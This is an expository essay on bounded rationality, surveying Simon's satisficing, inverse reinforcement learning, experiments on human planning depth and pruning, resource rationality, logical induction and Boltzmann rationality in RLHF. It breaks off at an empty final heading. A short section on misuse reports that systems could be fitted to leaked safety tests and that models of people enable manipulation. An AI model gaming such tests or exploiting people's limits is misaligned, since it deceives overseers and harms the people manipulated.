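# Modelling Bounded Rationality and the Limits of Human Foresight in AI Systems

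## What does it mean for an AI system to model human limits?

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of time, memory, information and computation. Everyone decides under such limits, so an AI system that learns from people, predicts them or works beside them rests on some assumption about those limits, even if only that they do not matter. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a research agenda of twenty-nine directions for technical work, Critch and Krueger (2020) illustrate why this assumption matters with two law students who fail a final examination. One has a poor memory and reads slowly, and most people would conclude that this student wanted to pass but could not. The other has a prodigious memory and reads fast, so it is more reasonable to suspect a lack of motivation. The observer draws different conclusions from the same behaviour because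 of what they know about each student's abilities.

Critch and Krueger also reverse the example. A client knows that her attorney has the best of intentions, but also that he nearly failed out of law school and needed many attempts at the bar exam. Facing a serious lawsuit, she might well look for someone else, because she still has to judge his ability.

### The parts of a model of a person

A model of a person may contain four things: what the person wants, what they believe, what they can anticipate, remember and compute, and the procedure that combines these to produce an action. The example of the law students shows why a model needs to represent wants and capacities separately. Another of Critch and Krueger's examples shows why it needs to represent beliefs separately too. A doctor prescribes penicillin for an ear infection to a patient who has had severe allergic reactions to it, and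 her intern knows about the allergy. If the intern assumes the doctor's beliefs are correct, he can only conclude that she wishes to harm the patient or that the patient is no longer allergic. The practical inference is that she doesn't know about the allergy, which leads him to ask whether she has allowed for it. In a model that can't represent false beliefs, her mistake would count as something she wanted.

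Capacities vary from day to day as well as from person to person. Critch and Krueger describe the head of a law firm who, in a busy week, answers a long email with a short thank-you, having missed the last line, in which a company she would like as a client asks whether she would take it on. Her assistant guesses that she didn't read that far and prompts her to reread the message. On a day when her schedule is clear, he forwards her a very long document without hesitation, because she reads fast and knows the subject. He assumes she wants the same things on both days but changes his estimate of how much she will take in.

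Researchers have studied some of these capacities more than others. *More Than Irrational* (2025) proposes a general model of agents with bounded memory. It reports little earlier work on memory outside particular applications, such as a model of touch-screen users that included some memory decay.

The procedure a person uses to make a decision is easy to overlook. Two people with the same wants, beliefs and capacities can still act differently if one compares every option and the other takes the first acceptable one. Much of the theory of bounded rationality began with this difference in procedure.

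### Simon's bounded rationality

Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. He was criticising the economists' ideal agent, who has complete information about the options, foresees their consequences perfectly and can work out which is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon had already set out to replace this ideal with a kind of rational behaviour that real organisms could manage with the information and computing capacity they have.

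In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the idea of bounded rationality to a field study of public playgrounds in Milwaukee in 1934–35. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. Their heads appeared to agree on the programme's aims and did not seem to be competing for power, yet they continually quarrelled over how to divide money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children's play. According to Simon's economics books, they should have shifted money from one to the other until the last dollar did as much good on either side. Simon concluded that they did not do this because they were intellectually unable to. Nobody had a measure of what a dollar achieved, and the two men pictured playgrounds differently, one as green space in a grey city and the other as a place where children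 played with adult guidance. An observer who assumed that both men calculated perfectly would have inferred from their quarrels that their aims conflicted.

Simon's alternative to maximising combines search and satisficing. The decision-maker has to look for options because he does not start with a full list. He has an aspiration level, an idea of how good an option he ought to find, and he satisfices by taking the first option that reaches it. The level rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. Simon's 1955 example is a man selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. He would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and he may have to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. A sale at $16,000 is therefore poor evidence of how much he would have valued $25,000.

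A selective search can take far less computation than an exhaustive one. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By searching only for lines that led to clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100. He tried this on only two positions and called the estimate rough, but the reduction would still be large even if the estimate were far off.

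Computer scientists have since separated several standards that are easy to confuse. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, a survey, set out four, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell:

- Perfect rationality: the agent maximises expected utility (the value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability) with every action.
- Calculative rationality: the agent would eventually arrive at the best choice, though perhaps too late to use it.
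- Bounded rationality in Simon's sense: the agent satisfices.
- Bounded optimality: the agent does at least as well as any other agent with the same computational resources.

Resource rationality applies bounded optimality to people. It is the hypothesis that they use their limited cognitive resources about as well as those limits allow. Simon made a weaker claim in 1955, allowing that the approximations people use may not be the best even for the computing power they have.

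### Behaviour equals planner applied to reward

AI researchers often compress the four parts of the model into two. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) gives an example that helps introduce the terms. A person believes there is a burger restaurant down the street, wants a burger for lunch and walks there. Suppose this person is an office worker who can also buy a sandwich in the canteen without walking down any streets, and that the restaurant is two streets away. A sandwich is worth 4 to her and a burger 10, and each street she walks subtracts 1 from the total.

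Those numbers are her reward function, which describes what she wants by assigning a value to each state or action. Her policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, she might always buy the sandwich when she is in the office at noon. Other people can observe her policy but not her reward function. The planner is the procedure, perfect or flawed, that turns the reward function into the policy.

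A planner's planning depth is the number of future steps it works through before choosing. If the office worker looks one step ahead, she compares a sandwich, worth 4, with walking one street, worth −1, and buys the sandwich. She makes the same choice if she looks two steps ahead, because walking two streets totals −2 and she still hasn't eaten. If she looks three steps ahead, she also counts the burger, worth 10, and 10 − 2 = 8 beats 4. The same preferences therefore lead her to the canteen at a depth of one or two and to the restaurant at a depth of three.

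Now suppose that a colleague sees her buy the sandwich. He knows how much the sandwich is worth to her and how much she dislikes walking, and he assumes that there is no limit to how far ahead she plans. He must then conclude that a burger is worth at most 6 to her, because otherwise she would have gone to get one, but it is actually worth 10. He could also go wrong if she believes that the restaurant is closed, because she will then buy the sandwich however far ahead she looks.

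Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write the relation as

*p*(*R*) = *π*

where *R* is the reward function, *p* the planner and *π* the policy. Behaviour equals planner applied to reward. In their formal setting *R* gives each pair of state and action a number between −1 and 1, *π* picks one action for each state, and *p* is a function from reward functions to policies. The planner has to carry all of the person's rationality and irrationality, which includes forgetfulness, short planning and false beliefs. Critch and Krueger have a version of the same equation, *B*(*p*) = *b*, in which (confusingly) *p* stands for preferences, *b* for behaviour and *B* for the mapping from one to the other. They list what *B* depends on besides beliefs: planning, attention, memory, the production of language and motor functions.

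Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, given an assumption about the planner. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) explains that every IRL method needs such an assumption about how policy relates to reward. The usual assumption is either that people choose optimally or that they make random mistakes, with worse mistakes less likely (Boltzmann rationality). Even for a fixed planner, several reward functions typically fit the same policy.

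Ho and Griffiths want a model of human decisions that is both accurate and general enough to apply to new situations, but they observe that improving accuracy has tended to reduce generality, and vice versa. The assumption that people maximise expected utility yields a prediction for any situation, but it is false. The catalogue of biases that psychologists have compiled since the 1970s describes particular cases more accurately, but it is hard to know which bias will dominate in a new one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the catalogue may lack some important bias, in which case inferences based on it would go wrong without warning. Both works favour resource rationality as a guide, since a modeller can derive behaviour in a new setting from a person's goals and the time and effort that thinking takes. Armstrong and Mindermann are more doubtful. They grant that one could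 in theory explain many biases as the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

### Uses of such a model

Ho and Griffiths distinguish forward models, which predict what people will do from assumptions about their beliefs, goals and desires, from inverse models, which infer those beliefs, goals and desires from what people do. Prediction sometimes requires only a person's policy, meaning what they do in each situation. For example, a canteen manager may be able to decide how many sandwiches to order from a good record of an office worker's past lunches. That record is of little use for predicting her choices once a second restaurant opens next door. It also doesn't help an assistant program decide whether to tell her about a restaurant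 that sells burgers, because the program has to know whether she prefers sandwiches or never considered the restaurant. Armstrong and Mindermann give similar reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying a policy: the system may have to outperform the person or act in a new environment.

A system can also use a model of human limits to decide when to help and when to hand over control. Critch and Krueger point out that a system which defers to people in confusing situations may do so exactly when the situation is too complex for them or when human biases do the most harm. For example, a self-driving car that returns control to its driver has to allow for the driver's reaction time. To follow a rule such as "defer to the human when the human is more likely to be right", a system has to estimate what the human believes and how reliable those beliefs are.

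Modelling human limits is harder when several decision-makers interact. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that designers should build machines that do not assume other agents are perfectly rational, and they note that most existing methods come from adversarial settings and may work poorly for cooperation. People also adjust to the system, as Ho and Griffiths stress, and may expect it to adjust to them. A mediator between two people also needs some account of their capacities. Critch and Krueger imagine two parties to an unrecorded verbal agreement, one with an excellent memory and one with a terrible one. If the forgetful party knows that he is forgetful, he may not trust the other to determine what they agreed. A system that modelled only their preferences would struggle to propose terms that both could accept.

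### Bounds on a reasoner

Critch and Krueger want researchers to be able to calculate upper and lower bounds on what a reasoner can do with given computational resources, which is more exact than saying that people are limited. The reasoner cannot perform above the upper bound and can be relied on to reach the lower one. To excuse the law student with the poor memory, an observer needs an upper bound on the student's ability that is below what the exam demands. To suspect the gifted student of indifference, the observer needs a lower bound that meets those demands, and even then the student may simply have had the wrong date. Lower bounds are harder to establish because a reasoner with ample resources may not use them well, so Critch and Krueger say that any non-trivial lower bound requires knowledge of other attributes of the system.

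Which bound matters depends on the task. People arranging human oversight of an AI system need a lower bound on the overseer's abilities and an upper bound on the system's to assess whether the system could find loopholes in the overseer's judgment. Security engineers need an upper bound on what a group of hackers could do together, although Critch and Krueger concede that most real breaches come from flaws in the designers' assumptions. Where people share an environment with many AI agents, upper bounds on the agents' abilities could help set a limit on how much computation the agents may use.

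In 2020 Critch and Krueger knew of no satisfactory axiomatic theory from which to derive such bounds. One obstacle is that probability theory requires a reasoner to give logically equivalent statements the same probability, and finding out that two statements are equivalent can take a great deal of computation. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

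The most promising attempt that Critch and Krueger discuss is the logical inductor, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It is a model of a bounded reasoner whose beliefs come to satisfy the laws of probability over time and whose predictions about other computer programs are well calibrated. As Critch and Krueger describe it, however, the theory gives no upper bounds on capability and no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need, so an engineer could not use it to predict what mistakes a person would make when working for an hour with a pencil.

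### Why the work is open to misuse

Critch and Krueger list possible harms for each of their research directions, and they call both the inference of human beliefs and the modelling of human cognition "dual use". They are also concerned that a theory of bounded rationality that predicted the results of machine-learning experiments would make some of them unnecessary and so speed up the field. They do not know whether that would raise or lower the overall risk to humanity.

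One concern is that making detailed models of people public could weaken safety testing. An independent institution could use such models to run simulated tests of AI systems before release. If developers also had the models, they could fit their systems to the tests, much as a student who has seen the exam questions can pass without learning the rest of the course.

The gravest harm Critch and Krueger list is manipulation. A detailed model of a person can be used to work out what that person would have to see or hear to adopt a certain belief, and they point out that social media companies already model their users to keep them engaged. They describe how a model could be used this way, but they don't measure how much a better model would add. In terms of the basic equation, Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an agent may be manipulating or overriding a person's preferences when it pushes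 the person towards situations in which the person's policy serves their own reward function very badly. For example, a canteen manager who knew that the office worker never looks more than two steps ahead could raise the price of the sandwich a good deal and still keep her as a customer, even though the burger was the better lunch from the start.

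## How far ahead do people plan, and why do they stop?

An office worker who looks exactly two steps ahead has a cut-off horizon, meaning that she counts everything up to that point and nothing beyond it. Economists have modelled players of games this way since at least the 1990s, and the approach is convenient because it reduces a person's foresight to one number. In experiments, however, people usually give distant outcomes some weight, though often the wrong weight. How far they look varies with the time they have, how practised they are and what they come across along the way.

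### A return that should not matter

Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) tested foresight in about the simplest setting that requires any. Their working paper, *Noisy Foresight*, had not gone through peer review. Each subject starts with a dollar and decides how much to withdraw immediately at a known safe return. Whatever she leaves in will later earn either a high or a low return, depending on chance. When she learns which it is, she can accept that return or take a fallback return instead. She has no opponent, and all the money arrives at the same time, so neither beliefs about other players nor impatience should affect her choice.

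In one of the problems the safe return is 1.5, the high return 2.2, the low return 0 and the fallback 1, with the high and low returns equally likely. The way to solve it is backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back to the present. If the high return comes up, she will accept it. If the low return comes up, she will take the fallback. A dollar left in therefore becomes either 2.2 or 1, which averages 1.6. In general, she should leave in the share *x* that maximises

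*p* · *u*(*xH* + (1 − *x*)*S*) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*xF* + (1 − *x*)*S*)

where *u* is her utility function, *p* the chance of the high return, and *H*, *S* and *F* the high, safe and fallback returns. The low return appears nowhere in this expression because she will never accept it. Raising it from 0 to 0.7 should change nothing.

Subjects faced twenty versions of the problem, in five groups of four. The fallback was always 1. Within each group, only the low return varied, taking the values 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The version with a low return of 1 served as the benchmark, because the low return then equals the fallback and a mistaken forecast of the later choice does no harm.

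| Group | Safe return | High return | Chance of high return | Average return on a dollar left in, with correct later choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 30% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 3 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 30% | 1.6 |

In group 5 the fallback is as good as the safe return, so leaving the money in can't do worse than withdrawing it. Anyone who foresees her later choice should leave the whole dollar in, however much she dislikes risk. To measure attitudes to risk separately, Chakraborty and Kendall also gave each subject five plain lotteries that matched the five groups but had the correct later choice built in.

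They recruited 249 people in the United States online and dropped those who had more than twice chosen a smaller return over a larger one in the second period, which left 214. In all five groups, and at every low return below the fallback, these subjects left less invested on average than they did in the benchmark. Roughly 60% of them left less invested when the low return was worse, although they rarely accepted that return when it was offered. (Dropping the people who often made that mistake partly explains why it was rare, but they were only about one in seven of those recruited.) The subjects did not learn over twenty problems. They repeatedly turned down the low return but kept investing as if they might accept it.

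The 60% includes everyone whose average went down, and a person who chose erratically could easily have been counted by luck. The 44% of subjects who put the whole dollar into the group 5 lottery provide better evidence, because that choice shows they were paying attention. Close to 90% of them invested less when the low return fell below the fallback, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

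### Why a cut-off horizon does not fit

A cut-off horizon can't produce this pattern, because the low return should have no effect on a subject wherever her horizon ends. If it ends before the second period, she ignores all the later returns, including the low one. If it includes the second period, she sees that she will refuse the low return, so she ignores it.

Some economists have proposed softer versions, in which a person treats payoffs beyond the horizon as random or takes the average of the best and the worst. Such a person would ignore the probabilities of later returns. Chakraborty and Kendall reject these versions too, because their subjects did respond to the probabilities. The evidence for this is weak in the two-period problems, where investment moved in the expected direction when the chance of the high return rose, but the difference was not statistically significant.

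A longer version of the task, run with 251 other people, gives clearer evidence. It adds a middle period in which the subject is offered either the high return or a poor one, and can cash out everything or continue. For someone who plans perfectly, each of these problems is identical to one of the two-period problems, and it doesn't matter whether the better chance of the high return comes in the middle period or the last. The timing did matter for subjects who had passed the attention check, and the direction of its effect depended on the irrelevant low return at the end.

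People invested about the same share of the dollar in the three-period problems (60%) as in the two-period ones (62%), so they did not simply retreat to safety when the problem became more complicated. But the final low return influenced them less when it was further away. Lowering it from 1 to 0 cut investment from 75% to 49% in the two-period problems, but only from 66% to 55% in the three-period ones. People also made more mistakes when the later choice arrived. When the high return came up in the middle period, they passed it up about a fifth of the time.

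Chakraborty and Kendall fitted several models to each person's choices. In the one that did best, which they call the "noisy self" model, the person expects to make mistakes later on, and expects fewer of them when more is at stake. The probability *q* that she gives to her own later choice being right is

*q* = exp(*νu*<sub>right</sub>) / [exp(*νu*<sub>right</sub>) + exp(*νu*<sub>wrong</sub>)]

where *u*<sub>right</sub> and *u*<sub>wrong</sub> are the utilities of the right and wrong choices and *ν* measures how sensitive she is to the difference. With a very large *ν*, she has perfect foresight. This is the formula for Boltzmann rationality, but here it describes a person's forecast of her behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. She can make this forecast and still choose perfectly when the time comes.

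In the fitted model, subjects gave themselves, on average, a 75% chance of choosing correctly in the two-period problems and 70% in the three-period ones. Suppose that the subject in the first problem above gives herself a 75% chance whichever return comes up. She then values a dollar left in at 1.45 if the low return is 1, and at about 1.33 if it is 0. The true value is 1.6 in both cases because she will never accept the low return, but that return still lowers her estimate.

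The models fitted better still when they also shrank each payoff by a constant factor for every period between it and the present. Chakraborty and Kendall call this cognitive discounting, because impatience can't explain it when all the money arrives at the same time. It may arise because people search forwards from the first choice and picture later payoffs less clearly. In the combined model, about 90% of subjects forecast their own actions imperfectly and about 70% discount for cognitive reasons.

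The response to the low return is directly visible in the data, but the 90% and 70% figures are one interpretation of it and depend on the model. Without discounting, between 40% and 60% of the subjects whose choices were not mostly noise were classified as rational, depending on which kind of mistake the model allowed. The estimates also rely on only four lottery choices to measure each person's attitude to risk.

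Chakraborty and Kendall caution that their subjects may have been able to look ahead to every payoff, since the problems had at most three periods. Their result counts against a cut-off in short problems, but people may still have one in long problems.

### Where people stop searching

Longer problems are harder because the number of possible sequences multiplies with every move. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers in London move between six boxes, using two buttons that led from each box to two others. Every move won or lost a fixed amount, and on each trial the volunteers had between two and eight moves to earn as much as possible. Eight moves allow 256 sequences. On half the trials, the volunteers had to commit to the whole sequence before moving.

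Some moves carried a large loss but could lead to a reward of 140 later. The loss was 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. In the 140 group, subjects could refuse to look past any large loss and give up nothing, because there was always an equally good route that avoided it. The same refusal cost subjects money in the 100 group, and more in the 70 group.

Subjects still refused. The researchers fitted a model in which the search along a branch stops with some probability at each step, and with a separate probability straight after a large loss. The model counts anything beyond the stopping point as zero. For 40 of the 46 subjects, stopping was more likely after a large loss than at other steps, and it was no less likely in the groups where it reduced their total reward. If a person stops half the time after a loss of 70, a reward of 140 behind it counts as only 70, so the pair seems worth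 0 instead of 70.

Abandoning a branch like this is called pruning. Dislike of losses could produce similar choices, and these subjects did weigh a loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain. But pruning still improved the model after the researchers accounted for this. Subjects accepted a loss of 70 at the start of a three-move problem but avoided the same sequence of moves when it came later in a five-move problem. Those who reported more symptoms of low mood pruned more after large losses, though all were well short of a diagnosis.

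People may also rely on past experience for the part of the future they don't search. One box often led to the large reward. With only one move left, subjects could not reach that reward, and moving to the box lost 20 when another move would have gained 20. They still moved to the box about 40% of the time, seemingly because it had led to the reward in earlier trials.

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, gave this idea a precise form. A person works through the first *k* steps and then relies on habit, a remembered estimate of how well things have usually gone from that point. The value of an action is

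*r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + … + *γ*<sup>*k*−1</sup>*r*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + *γ*<sup>*k*</sup>*Q*<sub>habit</sub>

where *k* is the planning depth, the *r* terms are the rewards she foresees at each step, *γ* is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and *Q*<sub>habit</sub> is the remembered value of whatever comes next. At a depth of zero she acts from habit alone.

In the test, thirty people each went through a three-stage task about 400 times. A first choice led to one of two middle situations, and a second choice led from there to one of four end points. Each choice had its usual result 70% of the time. One end point held a reward, which stayed there for about five rounds before moving. What people did after a win showed how far ahead they planned. A person acting from habit repeats the first choice she made before the win. If she plans one step, she picks the first choice that usually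 leads to the middle situation she won from. If she plans two steps, she aims for the winning end point. These strategies lead to different choices whenever the winning round included an unusual result.

Half the subjects had two seconds for each choice and the other half had 0.7 seconds. The hurried group relied less on full planning and more on planning one step and then using habit. This increased reliance on habit appeared after people won a round but not after they lost one, though the details are uncertain because each group had only fifteen people. For both groups, the best-fitting model did not include pure habit at the first choice.

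A model in which people plan to a cut-off and count nothing beyond it also fails here. Rewards came only at the end, so a person who looked one step ahead would have seen no difference between the two first choices, yet the subjects clearly had preferences between them. It also follows that a person who plans only a step or two can seem far-sighted in familiar surroundings, where her habits are good, but not when the surroundings change.

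Researchers can use board games to test whether practice extends foresight. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a board of four squares by nine. It is easy to learn but has about 10<sup>16</sup> unfinished positions. Their model of a player scores positions by counting simple patterns of pieces, explores the most promising lines first, prunes the poor ones and sometimes overlooks a pattern. After the researchers fitted it to individual players, it predicted 41% of the moves they had held out, far more than random guesses among the empty squares would. The squares it searched also resembled those that players looked at.

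Thirty people played this game over five sessions. Their fitted planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their playing strength by 90 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. People played faster in the later sessions, so taking more time doesn't explain the extra depth. A thousand users of a mobile app showed the same rise in depth over their first hundred games.

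In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead with more time but played no better. They also overlooked more patterns with 20 seconds, which may have cancelled the benefit.

The model's estimate of planning depth is four to six moves, counting those of both players, which is more than players report and more than earlier studies found. The estimate depends on the assumption that search stops at random, which means the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When the researchers let it stop once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimate fell. Estimated depth still rose with practice under a range of stopping rules, so the finding that experts plan further ahead than novices is much more reliable than any estimate of how many moves either group plans.

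People also adjust how far ahead they plan to the demands of the task, according to a 2025 study by Eluchans and colleagues cited in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a paper that infers planning depth from behaviour. People must use some rule, conscious or not, to make that adjustment.

### When another step of thinking pays

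Many decisions that people face are too complex for anyone to solve optimally, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out, so everyone has to stop thinking somewhere. Resource rationality suggests where: a person should think further only while the expected improvement in the decision exceeds the cost of thinking. If *c* is an amount of computation and *a<sub>c</sub>* is the action she would choose after it, she should choose *c* to maximise

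E[*U*(*a<sub>c</sub>*)] − cost(*c*)

where E is the expected value, *U* is utility, and the cost covers time, effort and anything else she could have done meanwhile. The value of computation (VOC) is what she gains, on balance, by doing *c* instead of acting at once:

VOC(*c*) = E[max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q<sub>c</sub>*(*a*)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) − cost(*c*)

Here *Q*<sub>0</sub>(*a*) is her present estimate of the value of action *a*, and *Q<sub>c</sub>*(*a*) is her estimate after the computation.

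The office worker is again choosing between a sandwich worth 4 in the canteen and a burger worth 10 at a restaurant, where the walk lowers her payoff by 2. Suppose now that the restaurant opens only every fourth day, and that she could work out whether it is open today by counting from her last visit. If she sets off without counting, she can expect 10 × ¼ − 2 = 0.5, so unless she counts, she does better to buy the sandwich. If she counts, then one time in four she finds that the restaurant is open and ends up with 8. The other three times she buys the sandwich and gets 4. That averages 5, which is 1 more than she gets without counting, so she should count if the effort lowers her payoff by less than 1.

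By the same calculation, she should not count if a rushed lunch hour raises the penalty for counting to 1.5. If the burger were worth 14, counting would gain her 2, which is more than 1.5, so she should count even in a rush. If the sandwich were worth 9, it would be better than the burger on any day, so she would have no reason to count, however small the penalty.

Judging each step of thought on its own can make a person stop too soon. In the earlier version of this example, the second step ahead didn't change her choice but the third did, so she would have missed the third if she had required every step to be worth the effort by itself. To do better, she has to estimate the value of whole sequences of steps in advance, which can take more computation than choosing a lunch. People presumably don't do this calculation each time, so the hypothesis has to be that their habits of thought come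 close to its result.

Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) derived the best planning strategies for a planner with limited resources and compared them with people's planning, which they tracked through mouse movements. Exploring the most promising line first was nearly optimal only in some circumstances. People adapted their planning to the circumstances. Their planning broadly matched the optimal model, with systematic departures, and did not match any single rule of thumb.

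### Can a cost of thinking explain anything at all?

A theory with a free cost term is hard to refute, because some cost will fit any single decision. The cost must have been below 1 if the office worker counts and above 1 if she doesn't. If the cost can also differ between people, occasions and kinds of thought, some set of costs will fit any record of decisions.

The theory becomes testable when researchers set in advance how much effort they assume planning takes. They can estimate that effort in one condition and hold the estimate constant in the next. They can make planning harder or raise the stakes, then check that people's planning depth changes as predicted. Or they can track how people search through their options, so that a successful model has to reproduce how people think as well as what they choose.

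People planned less deeply under time pressure in experiments by Keramati and colleagues and by van Opheusden and colleagues, as the theory predicts. This is weak support, because any theory in which thinking takes time predicts the same result. The results of Callaway and colleagues are stronger support, because people changed how they searched to suit the problem. Callaway and colleagues suggest that the remaining departures from the theory's predictions might come from undiscovered cognitive constraints. They may be right, but any failure of the theory could be explained this way, which is the objection to it.

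The pruning experiment is harder to explain this way. If people weighed what they would give up by ignoring what lies beyond a loss, they should have pruned less when they had more to give up, but Huys and colleagues found that they pruned just as much. One could reply that pruning after losses is beneficial on average over a lifetime. Testing that reply would require establishing which situations make up the lifetime, and Armstrong and Mindermann's doubts about reconstructing ancestral environments apply here too.

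The investment task raises a similar difficulty. Foreseeing the later choice only requires comparing two numbers, which subjects do easily when the choice arrives. In group 5, a subject gives up an average of 60 cents for each dollar she withdraws, compared with 10 cents in groups 1 to 3. If thinking ahead takes a fixed amount of effort, the error should be less common in group 5, but the irrelevant return significantly lowered investment there too. The theory can explain this only if comparing the numbers in advance takes far more effort than comparing them on the spot, which may be true but needs separate evidence.

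Someone modelling people can therefore rely on resource rationality to predict whether planning will get deeper or shallower when time or complexity changes. The modeller still has to learn from data how people react to losses and how badly they forecast themselves.

### Why limited reasoners have no agreed axioms

The office worker gives the restaurant a one-in-four chance of being open today, but she already knows how often it opens and when she last went. Those facts settle the answer, which depends only on whether the number of days since her visit is divisible by four. Under the standard axioms of probability, logically equivalent statements must have the same probability, so she should already be certain whether it is open. Counting the days would then have no value, because it would teach her nothing. To calculate whether counting is worthwhile, she needs a kind of uncertainty that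 these axioms forbid.

Most of Chakraborty and Kendall's subjects treated the four problems in each group as different, although the problems are equivalent for anyone who follows the reasoning through.

The axioms could be weakened to require equal probabilities only for statements that the reasoner has already shown to be equivalent, but they would then rule out very little. A person who hasn't yet tried to factorise 8,051 (it is 83 × 97) could give any probability to its being prime, however unreasonable. Meeting the full requirement can take unlimited computation, and Critch and Krueger knew of no satisfactory alternative.

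Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction sets an intermediate standard. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. A reasoner meets the standard if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits at those prices while risking only a limited sum. For example, unless there is a quick way to predict remote digits of π, the reasoner will learn to put the chance that one of them is a 7 at about one in ten until it has computed the digit, because a trader could profit from prices that stayed too high or too low. The office worker needs this kind of belief before she counts.

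Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet the standard, but the guarantees concern the long run, and the program's beliefs may be foolish for a long time before then. Logical induction is also only a theory of belief. It doesn't account for the time and effort that thinking takes, and it has no rule for choosing what to compute next, so it can't help the office worker decide when to stop counting and buy the sandwich.

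## Can human limits be treated as random error?

AI researchers seldom model how people search or why they stop. When researchers infer people's preferences from their behaviour, or train language models on their ratings, they usually assume Boltzmann rationality, which treats mistakes as random and represents all of a person's limits with a single number.

### The formula

If *V*(*a*) is the value of option *a*, the probability that a person chooses it is

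*P*(*a*) = exp(*βV*(*a*)) / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> exp(*βV*(*b*))

where the sum runs over all the options and *β* is the rationality parameter. When *β* is zero she chooses completely at random, and as *β* grows she comes closer to always choosing the best option.

Suppose she can choose one of two prizes, worth 5 and 2. With *β* at 1, her chance of choosing the better one is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−3</sup>), or about 95%. With *β* at 0.1, it is 57%. If the second prize were worth 4.5, her chance with *β* at 1 would be only 62%, which means she makes small mistakes more often than large ones. Only the difference in value matters, so with *β* at 1, prizes worth 105 and 102 also give 95%.

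In RLHF, people compare two outputs of a language model, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each output a score *r*. With two options the formula becomes

*P*(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>)))

When *β* is 1, this is the 1952 Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used to rank sports teams. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this amounts to fitting a logit model, a standard tool for studying consumers' choices. Game theorists use the same formula in quantal response equilibrium, where players allow for each other's mistakes.

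### Three ways to derive it

The oldest justification is the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. It implies that each option has a positive desirability *v*, and that a person chooses an option with probability equal to its *v* divided by the sum of *v* over all the options. Adding a third option therefore can't change the odds between the first two. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) explains that Luce's rule becomes the Boltzmann formula if desirability is the exponential of reward. The exponential form is a further assumption, because the axiom doesn't determine how desirability depends on reward.

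A second justification starts from the observer's ignorance. Suppose he knows what each of several prizes is worth and how much a person wins on average, but nothing else about how she chooses. With three or more prizes, many sets of probabilities would produce the same average. Under the principle of maximum entropy, he picks the most evenly spread set, since any other would assume information he doesn't have. That set follows the Boltzmann formula. The randomness reflects what the observer doesn't know, and the person may not be choosing at random.

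The third justification is about the person herself. In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) describe a decision as a change from prior probabilities *p*<sub>0</sub>, which she would follow without thinking, to final probabilities *p*. They assume that the cost of such a change depends only on the probabilities, adds up over successive steps and is higher for less probable events. Only a logarithm meets these conditions. She should therefore choose *p* to maximise

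Σ *p*(*a*)*V*(*a*) − (1/*β*) Σ *p*(*a*) log[*p*(*a*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*a*)]

The first term is what she expects to win, and the second is a penalty for processing information. In the solution, *p*(*a*) is proportional to *p*<sub>0</sub>(*a*)exp(*βV*(*a*)), which is the Boltzmann formula if all the options start out equally likely.

For the prizes worth 5 and 2, with *β* at 1 and even starting odds, tossing a coin wins 3.5 on average and carries no penalty. Always choosing the better prize carries a penalty of 0.69, which leaves 4.31. Choosing it about 95% of the time wins 4.86 on average with a penalty of 0.50, which leaves 4.36, the best she can do. She still makes some errors because removing them would increase the penalty by more than it would increase her winnings.

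### A prize that is hard to find

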